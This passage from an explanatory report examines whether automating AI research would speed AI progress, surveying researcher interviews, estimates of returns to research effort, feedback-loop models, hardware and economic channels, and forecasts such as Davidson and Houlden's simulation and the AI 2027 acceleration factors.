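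But people do have some evidence about where they are. One of Forethought's interviewees said that experiments already had to wait for compute, and staff at Anthropic have more ideas than the company can pursue. SlowCorp would have no such queue, because it must use a year's worth of compute in a week, which gives each researcher 625,000 chips. The growth in compute is also less persuasive if full-scale experiments are what matters, because training runs grew as well. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* made this objection and added that compute might have helped much less if nobody had been allowed to run larger experiments.

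Another participant argued that SlowCorp would do badly mainly because its methods were designed for a company with more people and fewer chips. If AI research had always had so few people, researchers would have automated more of the routine work and split training runs over more chips so that each run finished in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower. AutomatedCorp would hardly have this problem, because it would have fifty years of thinking time to adapt its methods.

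The comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI labour would have almost no effect. It supports the figure of twenty much less, because that figure depends on how quickly extra labour loses value when chips are scarce.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought also asked its five interviewees how much faster AI would improve with 900 times the research labour. They estimated how quickly that much labour would produce the progress that normally takes a given number of years.

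| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the first 3 years' worth, 2 to 2.5 times for 10 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

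Only the third researcher clearly expected a ten-fold pace to last. The fourth expected that pace at first, and the fifth thought it possible later. Most saw the time and compute needed for experiments as the main obstacle.

These answers imply that extra effort speeds up research less than most economic models assume. If 900 times the labour makes progress ten times as fast, the exponent λ in the research equation is about 0.34. The second researcher's answer implies a λ of 0.18. The lowest of the proposed values discussed earlier was 0.5. The interviewees probably accounted for chip shortages, which the research equation leaves out.

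Their more detailed answers show where they disagree. If the gains from avoiding bugs, designing better experiments and using smaller ones are multiplied together, experimental work becomes 40 to 200 times as fast on the third researcher's estimates, but only 1.6 times as fast on the first researcher's. The real totals would be lower because the gains overlap. The fifth researcher's figures give a factor of about 1.4, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that progress would be five to ten times as fast. They may have expected most of the gain to come from elsewhere, or may not have compared the two answers.

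Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its interviewers' professional contacts. Forethought believes their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The five also answered in March 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so none had seen AI run experiments on the scale now normal at large AI companies.

Owen's interviews from the same year are a reason not to rely too heavily on such forecasts. One of the eight researchers he interviewed called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic limit for the next five years. Two expected agents that would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, and companies had such agents within about two years. But it is easier to check whether an agent can run an experiment than whether a thousand agents would make the whole field ten times faster.

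### When a ten-fold pace is within reach

If λ is 0.5, making research ten times faster would take a hundred times as much effort. To reach that level, AI would have to do about 83% of the work if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value, or 99% if σ is 0. A company would also need AI labour equivalent to at least 99 times that of its human staff. Leading developers probably have enough chips for that if AI researchers need no more compute to run than present models, but those chips would not be available for experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run its researchers.

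If the supply of experimental compute stays the same, each hour of chip time has to produce ten times as much progress. Three separate improvements of about 2.2-fold each would be enough, such as fewer wasted runs, better choices and smaller tests. Two of Forethought's interviewees estimated a gain of around tenfold or more, and two gave far lower estimates.

Speeding up software progress ten-fold would not make AI systems improve ten times as fast, because some of their improvement comes from larger training runs. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If software progress became ten times as fast and training compute grew as before, time horizons would grow about five times as fast. For time horizons to grow ten times as fast, software progress would have to be about 21 times as fast, which is close to Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess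 for AutomatedCorp.

A ten-fold pace is therefore most likely at a company whose AI systems can do nearly all the research and can predict the results of large experiments from much smaller ones better than people can. If AI does 90% of the work but people still choose the experiments, and every important idea needs a test near full scale, progress would more likely be two or three times as fast.

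## Would faster AI research keep speeding itself up?

Faster AI research might keep speeding itself up once AI does nearly all of the work, but nobody has good enough data to tell. Better AI systems add to research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger. Most estimates from past progress slightly favor acceleration, but most of their uncertainty ranges allow the opposite. The estimates also come from a period when AI companies used far more chips each year. In mid-2026 the feedback was probably still too weak to sustain itself.

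### The condition for acceleration

Because ideas get harder to find, research effort has to keep growing to sustain the same pace of progress. Companies have to hire more people if people do the research, but better software can supply the extra effort if AI does it.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. A company that can run a million AI researchers will be able to run two million once its software needs half as much computing power. Research effort, E, is then proportional to software quality, A:

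E = kA

where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues put this into the research equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ, and get

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

where c is k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of AI progress:

(dA/dt) / A = c A^(λ−β)

If λ (how much extra research effort speeds up progress) is larger than β (how fast ideas get harder to find), progress accelerates as software improves. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

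The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, a company that doubles its cumulative effort makes its software four times as efficient, so it can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires only twice as much effort as the last, so it takes less time. If r is 0.5, the company can run only 1.4 times as many researchers after the first doubling, and the next one takes longer.

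The table shows how long successive doublings of software efficiency would take, if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.3 months | 1.6 months |

If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is exactly 1, it improves at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last for as long as r stays above 1.

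The assumption that E is proportional to A is safest when better software only makes AI researchers cheaper to run. Better software can also make each researcher more capable, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that E is still proportional to A in this case, but say this is open to question. If no number of mediocre researchers could replace one brilliant one, gains in ability would add more effort than the equation implies.

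### Estimates from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 2.

Both rates are hard to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects figures for several kinds of software. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For systems that play the board game Go, it halved about every 4 months, although that figure covers a shorter period and comes from a rougher analysis.

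For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on an efficiency doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running.

Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers that research effort at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every ten months. With that figure, r is about 1.6 if software efficiency doubles every 6 months, and about 1.2 if it doubles every 8. However, the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, so they don't cover the same period as the efficiency estimates.

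Tadepalli also compares published estimates, including those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields | Range only | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
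| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the chess estimate has a central value below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to AI research and also the highest, and its 90% interval lies just above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill also studied a third area of AI. The 90% interval there is 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with anything from rapid fading to rapid acceleration.

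Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Counting too few or too many people does not matter if the count grew at the same rate as the actual effort. But if language models improved partly because of ideas from a neighbouring field that grew faster, effort grew faster than the count, and the true r is lower than they estimated.

Most of the estimates also leave out many improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools, because they measure only the computing power needed to train a model. Counting these improvements would raise r. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the computing power needed to run models, and nobody knows whether r is similar for running and training.

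### Better algorithms or more chips?

The biggest doubt about these estimates is whether the software would have improved as much without more chips. Companies were training ever larger models throughout the period, and some improvements only help large models. The transformer, for example, gives much larger gains when a developer has a lot of computing power. If the number of chips had stopped growing, the same researchers might have achieved much less, and r would be lower.

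Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

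Companies could still make substantial progress without new chips, because they already have enormous numbers of them and could find better ways to use large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report rates of progress from the same research of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If effort grew 2.4-fold a year, r would be about 1.1 for the largest models and 0.5 for small ones. So whether past progress implies acceleration may depend on the size of the model.

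Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the capability of an AI system is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips. AI researchers could then keep finding better algorithms without any effect on AI capabilities. Nobody thinks reality is this extreme, but a milder version would make progress look self-sustaining at first and then slow it down.

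### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could speed up if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held and nothing else slowed it down. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

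If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. After eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is ten times what it was at the start.

The 17 months begin when AI can do all the research, which has not happened yet. The calculation also assumes that progress will be as fast then as it is today. It would probably be faster, because replacing thousands of researchers with millions of AI ones would speed it up immediately. But the calculation also ignores shortages of data and of chips for experiments.

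The result also depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.5, the lowest of the values discussed earlier, and r is the same as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, then β is 0.36 and λ − β is 0.14. Progress still accelerates, but it takes almost 24 doublings, or about three years and eight months, to become ten times as fast. Changing λ while keeping r the same can therefore shift the date of a ten-fold pace by more than two years.

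If the equation is extended past 17 months, software quality becomes infinite at about 19 months, because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen, since some problems must be solved in sequence and chips can only run so fast. But we can't tell from the equation when it stops being accurate. It might hold up to a ten-fold pace or fail after the first few doublings.

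### Does current AI help enough?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether current AI systems, which do only some of it, already help enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They divide the feedback into three steps: more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort.

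For each step, they use an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of the three is above 1:

return to research × response of capability to algorithms × response of effort to capability > 1

They estimate the first elasticity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled each year. They base the second on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the compute used to train a model raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. This gives a second elasticity of 6.5 in their units.

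Nobody has measured the third directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a four-fold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the four-fold figure is too high, so the true percentage is probably lower. The calculation also combines figures for two different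 models, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

The verdict would change if the return to research were 1.9, roughly Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models. The threshold would then fall to about 8% per point, and 9% would be enough. The two estimates are not strictly interchangeable, because Cunningham and colleagues count chips as part of research effort and Ho and Whitfill count people. But the return is uncertain enough that the gap between 9% and 15% gives little reassurance.

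AI's contribution per point is probably rising too. In October, Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. A doubling meets the 15% threshold if the newer model scores no more than about 4.5 points higher. That is possible, but informal polls are too weak to establish it.

The third elasticity can also be estimated without surveys. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one extra point of capability relative to more copies. Older studies imply that one point is worth the same as 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, companies would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 15%, even spending the whole budget on them would fall slightly short.

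No company publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and it could now be tiny or large. The estimates of what a point is worth also predate today's agents, so this method is no more reliable than the surveys.

Even if progress passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that both use computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If they use equal amounts at first, reducing one to zero only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the easy gains, then stalls until people improve the rest.

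### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli drops the assumptions that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

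Progress can keep accelerating only if AI gets cheaper to run and takes on new tasks, and does both fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks people still have to do hold up the research. If it takes on new tasks but gets no cheaper, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, and research effort stops growing.

Each condition has its own version of r. The first compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort:

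efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The figures are annual growth rates in logarithms. The second measures how fast the limit set by human tasks rises compared with research effort:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

Here 1.93 is the yearly growth of AI's time horizon, and 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from software. The 1.31 converts longer horizons into a smaller share of work that only people can do. The 0.39 is 1 − σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is 0.61 as before.

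Both results are above 1, so Tadepalli's central estimates imply that progress would keep accelerating. But the first is so close to 1 that it would imply the opposite if efficiency returns were about 6% lower. To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from a plausible range.

| Condition met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
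| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this share as the probability of such an acceleration. It depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and for training. Including them would presumably lower the share, perhaps by a lot.

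The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest growth in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing this growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Current estimates of the rate differ more than ten-fold. The highest comes from the falling price of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and the lowest from the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale.

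Tadepalli's model may also understate what very capable AI could do. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, he would count that only as greater efficiency at a task AI could already do. Others expect such judgement to be a main cause of any acceleration.

### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if AI researchers became slightly better every second. In practice, they have to finish an improvement before they can use it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth without limit is possible.

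Suppose each new AI system takes three months to build. Each year then brings only four new systems, each better than the last by a finite amount. However large those improvements are, capability cannot become infinite by a particular date. The same is true if the build time falls to a week or an hour but no further.

Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter of a year and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they don't fit into any finite period, because the sum grows without limit. Capability must also keep rising past every level, but the gain from each round can be small, and can even shrink. In Ord's analysis, shortening the rounds matters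 much more than enlarging the gains.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades, and a better method for the main training run can take months. An agent can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would soon run out.

This does not rule out a large acceleration. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and kept accelerating this way for years, it would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite on every future date. Ord expects something like this by default if AI automates its own development. Progress would speed up while the rounds got shorter, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off.

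Ord's argument makes the later part of the 17-month calculation harder to believe. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If each new generation of models still took three months, it would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last. Shorter generations would need smaller efficiency gains, so a ten-fold pace probably requires much quicker ways to improve models, whatever the value of r.

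The simple equation assumes that the relationship between software quality and progress always has the same mathematical form. Ord shows that without this assumption, no finite stretch of past data is enough to determine whether growth will head for infinity. An r above 1 over the past ten years would be a reason to expect acceleration for some time, but no guarantee that it would continue.

### Hardware and the wider economy

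All the calculations above hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI also brings in money for more chips and could help design better ones. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) built a model of several technologies that help one another improve and the economy that funds them. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

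Technologies can accelerate together even when none of them could do so alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises the rate of discoveries in that technology by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither can sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, the rate of discoveries in each rises by 1.1%, so the two keep speeding each other up.

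The full model uses a table of numbers to describe how strongly each input affects the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback, is above 1. In the made-up example, it is 1.1.

Cunningham and colleagues use this result to include economic feedback in their condition for accelerating progress. Besides the software channel, they count two channels through which better AI can earn money for further progress. One pays for chips and data for training, and the other pays for chips for running and testing AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the strengths of the three channels add up to more than 1. Their 9% estimate puts the software channel at about 0.6, so the other two would have to add up to more than about 0.4.

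If the money bought only chips for training, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise income by about 6%. The world economy has shown no effect close to that size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

A single AI company could come closer. Such companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which lets them buy more chips. But investors expecting future profits have paid for much of their spending so far, so it is hard to tell how much extra money each improvement brings in. The companies also buy from the same chip makers, so prices could rise if they all spent more at once.

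The hardware and money channels are slower than the software one. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, but new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Local opposition can delay them further, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. So hardware and money could sustain an acceleration that software could not, but they are unlikely to produce one within a few months.

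### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the apparent disagreement is about terms. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress happening in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capability becoming infinite in finite time. If progress became ten times as fast and its pace then levelled off, that might count as an explosion under the first definition but not the second.

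The letter r causes similar confusion. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, instead of the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, and with Chan and colleagues' averages both are 1.39. But if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, the ratio is still 1.39 while Ord's exponent is 1.14, so a reader who mixed them up would misjudge how fast progress accelerates.

The finding that present feedback is too weak is also consistent with an r above 1, because the finding applies to systems in 2026 that still depend heavily on people, while the r applies to systems that do all the research. Feedback could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

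Researchers disagree about how to treat the last tasks that people do. Chan and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, start from full automation, when no tasks are left for people. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does everything, but progress still accelerates if the human share shrinks fast enough. If people kept doing one small but essential task for years, such as judging which results to trust, the estimates that assume full automation would not apply, and in Tadepalli's model people would eventually limit the pace.

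It is also unclear how much of past progress would have happened with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill's figure of r = 1.89 for language models implies a strong acceleration if software improved mostly because of research. If it improved largely because researchers had ever larger computers, r could have been below 1 over the same period. A company could test this by giving some teams more AI labour but no extra chips and measuring how much faster they improve a model of fixed size.

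## Could AI research effort grow a thousand-fold, and how much progress would it buy?

AI research effort could grow a thousand-fold on existing chips once AI can do a researcher's whole job at about today's running costs. Progress would speed up far less. In one detailed forecast, 900 times the present labour makes software improve about eight times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. Other forecasts go up to 2,000 times as fast, but they are extrapolated from small surveys to AI systems far better than any human researcher, and nobody has data on how much such systems would help.

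### Counting AI researchers

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of the AI workforce on tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough chips for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The number of researchers is then

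10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million. The number of tokens in a day's work could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. A company with 5,000 would need five million AI researchers for a thousand-fold increase, which is well inside that range but above its lower end.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), which gives a central estimate of 7 million digital workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Its weakest step is converting tokens into human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. If a model's token does as much work as a person's, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person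 an hour, and at that rate the same chips would support only 2.4 to 24 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000.

The token estimates assume that expert-level AI will need no more computing power than today's systems. If it needs a hundred times as much, the estimate of 20 million researchers falls to 200,000, and the company with 5,000 staff gets 40 times its present research effort instead of 4,000 times.

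A disadvantage of that size might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of expert research fell as fast, a hundred-fold disadvantage would disappear in under two years. Chan and colleagues calculate that present efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

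The estimates also count every chip that OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve its customers. A company that moved all its chips to research would lose most of its income. The AI workers would multiply research effort a thousand-fold only if they could do nearly all of the research, since any tasks left to people would limit the total.

### Why the pace would rise less

If progress grows with the square root of effort, making progress a thousand times faster takes a million times the effort. The company with 5,000 researchers would need five billion AI researchers, which is 25 times the top of Chan and colleagues' range.

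Even five billion might not be enough, because research may be unable to absorb so many workers at once. In the usual growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) adds a ceiling by limiting effective effort to the smaller of the labour available and the labour that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let several AI agents share a project.

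Suppose a laboratory has enough tools for 100 times its present labour, and its rate of progress grows with the square root of effort. A hundred-fold increase in labour then makes progress ten times as fast. A thousand-fold increase has the same effect, because nine-tenths of the workers have nothing useful to do.

The ceiling exists partly because many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten each one. It also cannot try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter (a number that training adjusts) could only be 0 or 1, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

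Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers may eventually train teams of AIs whose members think more differently from one another than people do. This diversity and the ease of sharing code and results could greatly raise the number of researchers who can work at once.

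After that, the outcome depends on how fast the coordination tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as AI labour grows, the usual condition for acceleration (r above 1) still applies. If they improve more slowly than AI labour grows but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

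Nobody has measured which of these is right. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. He makes a good case that a ceiling exists, but he doesn't estimate how high it is. A ceiling at a hundred thousand times today's effort would make little difference to a thousand-fold increase.

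### Three or ten years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates what might happen after a nearly thousand-fold increase in AI research effort. In the simulation, a company has the workforce from Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI systems for each human researcher, all as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more chips and doesn't pause its work for safety checks or legal review.

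Software progress in the model depends on research labour L and experimental compute C, which combine into research effort:

E = L^w × C^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of labour, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.5 so that labour and chips matter equally. The formula's elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1, which is between the two conflicting estimates from Whitfill and Wu.

They also set λ, which discounts for duplicated work among researchers working in parallel, at 0.6. Thirty times as many researchers then make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 30^0.5, or 5.5, with no discount for duplication, because one fast researcher does not repeat its own work. Together the two make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of researchers suggested 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central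 estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r), with chips fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of researchers doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

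Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With the middle values, the first doubling takes about 11 days instead of the recent three months, and the next is about 3% shorter, so most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump.

The same is true of the odds for a whole year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress and extra chips the other half. Because the simulation adds no chips, fitting three years of AI progress into one year requires six years of software progress in that year. The table's last column shows the odds if the pace stayed at its initial level, using the same range of initial speed-ups.

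| AI progress | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the pace stayed at its initial level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The two columns nearly match for a full year, seemingly because runs in which progress speeds up further offset runs in which it fades. Feedback matters much more over shorter periods, doubling the chance of three years' progress in four months. If 900 times the labour would only double or triple the pace of software progress, the one-year odds are therefore far below 57%.

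Davidson and Houlden also tried allowing time to retrain each new generation of AI, which hardly changed the results. Letting AI's help build up gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, probably because that version starts with higher returns and more room for improvement. They don't expect progress to be 30 times as fast over a whole year without a radically new approach to AI. They also say readers should take no more than one significant figure seriously.

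To show how dramatic the result could be, they describe a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After six years' worth of progress, it has 30 million researchers who think 120 times as fast as a person. Each is better than the top human experts by about three times the gap between those experts and the median expert.

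That company would previously have had 1,000 human researchers, one for every 30 AI systems. If we count only the number of AI systems and their speed, its research effort would rise first to 900,000 researcher-equivalents and then to 3.6 billion, which is 3.6 million times the original effort. That increase would produce six years' worth of progress.

### The acceleration factors in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of larger factors comes from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how much faster algorithms would improve with AI's help than without it at each of four milestones, if training compute did not grow. The table shows their central estimates.

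| Milestone | Ability | Acceleration factor | Time to the next milestone without AI's help | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder, 30 times as fast | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best AI researcher at the whole job, 30 times as fast | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
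| Artificial superintelligence | Is far better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

The workforce in the first two factors is about the same size as Davidson and Houlden's, with 30 AI systems for each human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain can run these systems on 5% of its computing power. They expect that share to support the equivalent of 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best people, or 1.5 million researchers. That is slightly below the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range.

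They reached the factor of 5 by listing what a company could do if coding took almost no time. It could give all its chips to the most important project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs (1.2 to 2) and design more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5). They then took off up to a fifth because identical AI coders would share the same blind spots. With that reduction, the gains multiply to about 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

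The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this too high and trusted two other calculations more. One begins with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at leading companies, who rely more on chips, and 22% if those researchers had a thirtieth of their compute. If people worked 30 times as fast, each hour of their work would have a thirtieth of the compute, so progress would be 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. Having more researchers multiplies that by 3, having better ones multiplies it by 2.5, and the loss of diversity lowers the result to 26.

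The other calculation uses Forethought's five interviews from March 2024, in which researchers expected, on average, that 900 times the labour would make AI progress about five times as fast. Doubling that to convert from all AI progress to software alone, then multiplying by 2.5 to account for better researchers, makes software progress about 25 times as fast.

The two results agree closely, but they are not independent, since both use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from asking eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff how much faster research would go if everyone matched their company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the initial speed-up also draws on the five interviews and on *AI 2027*, so the broad agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems.

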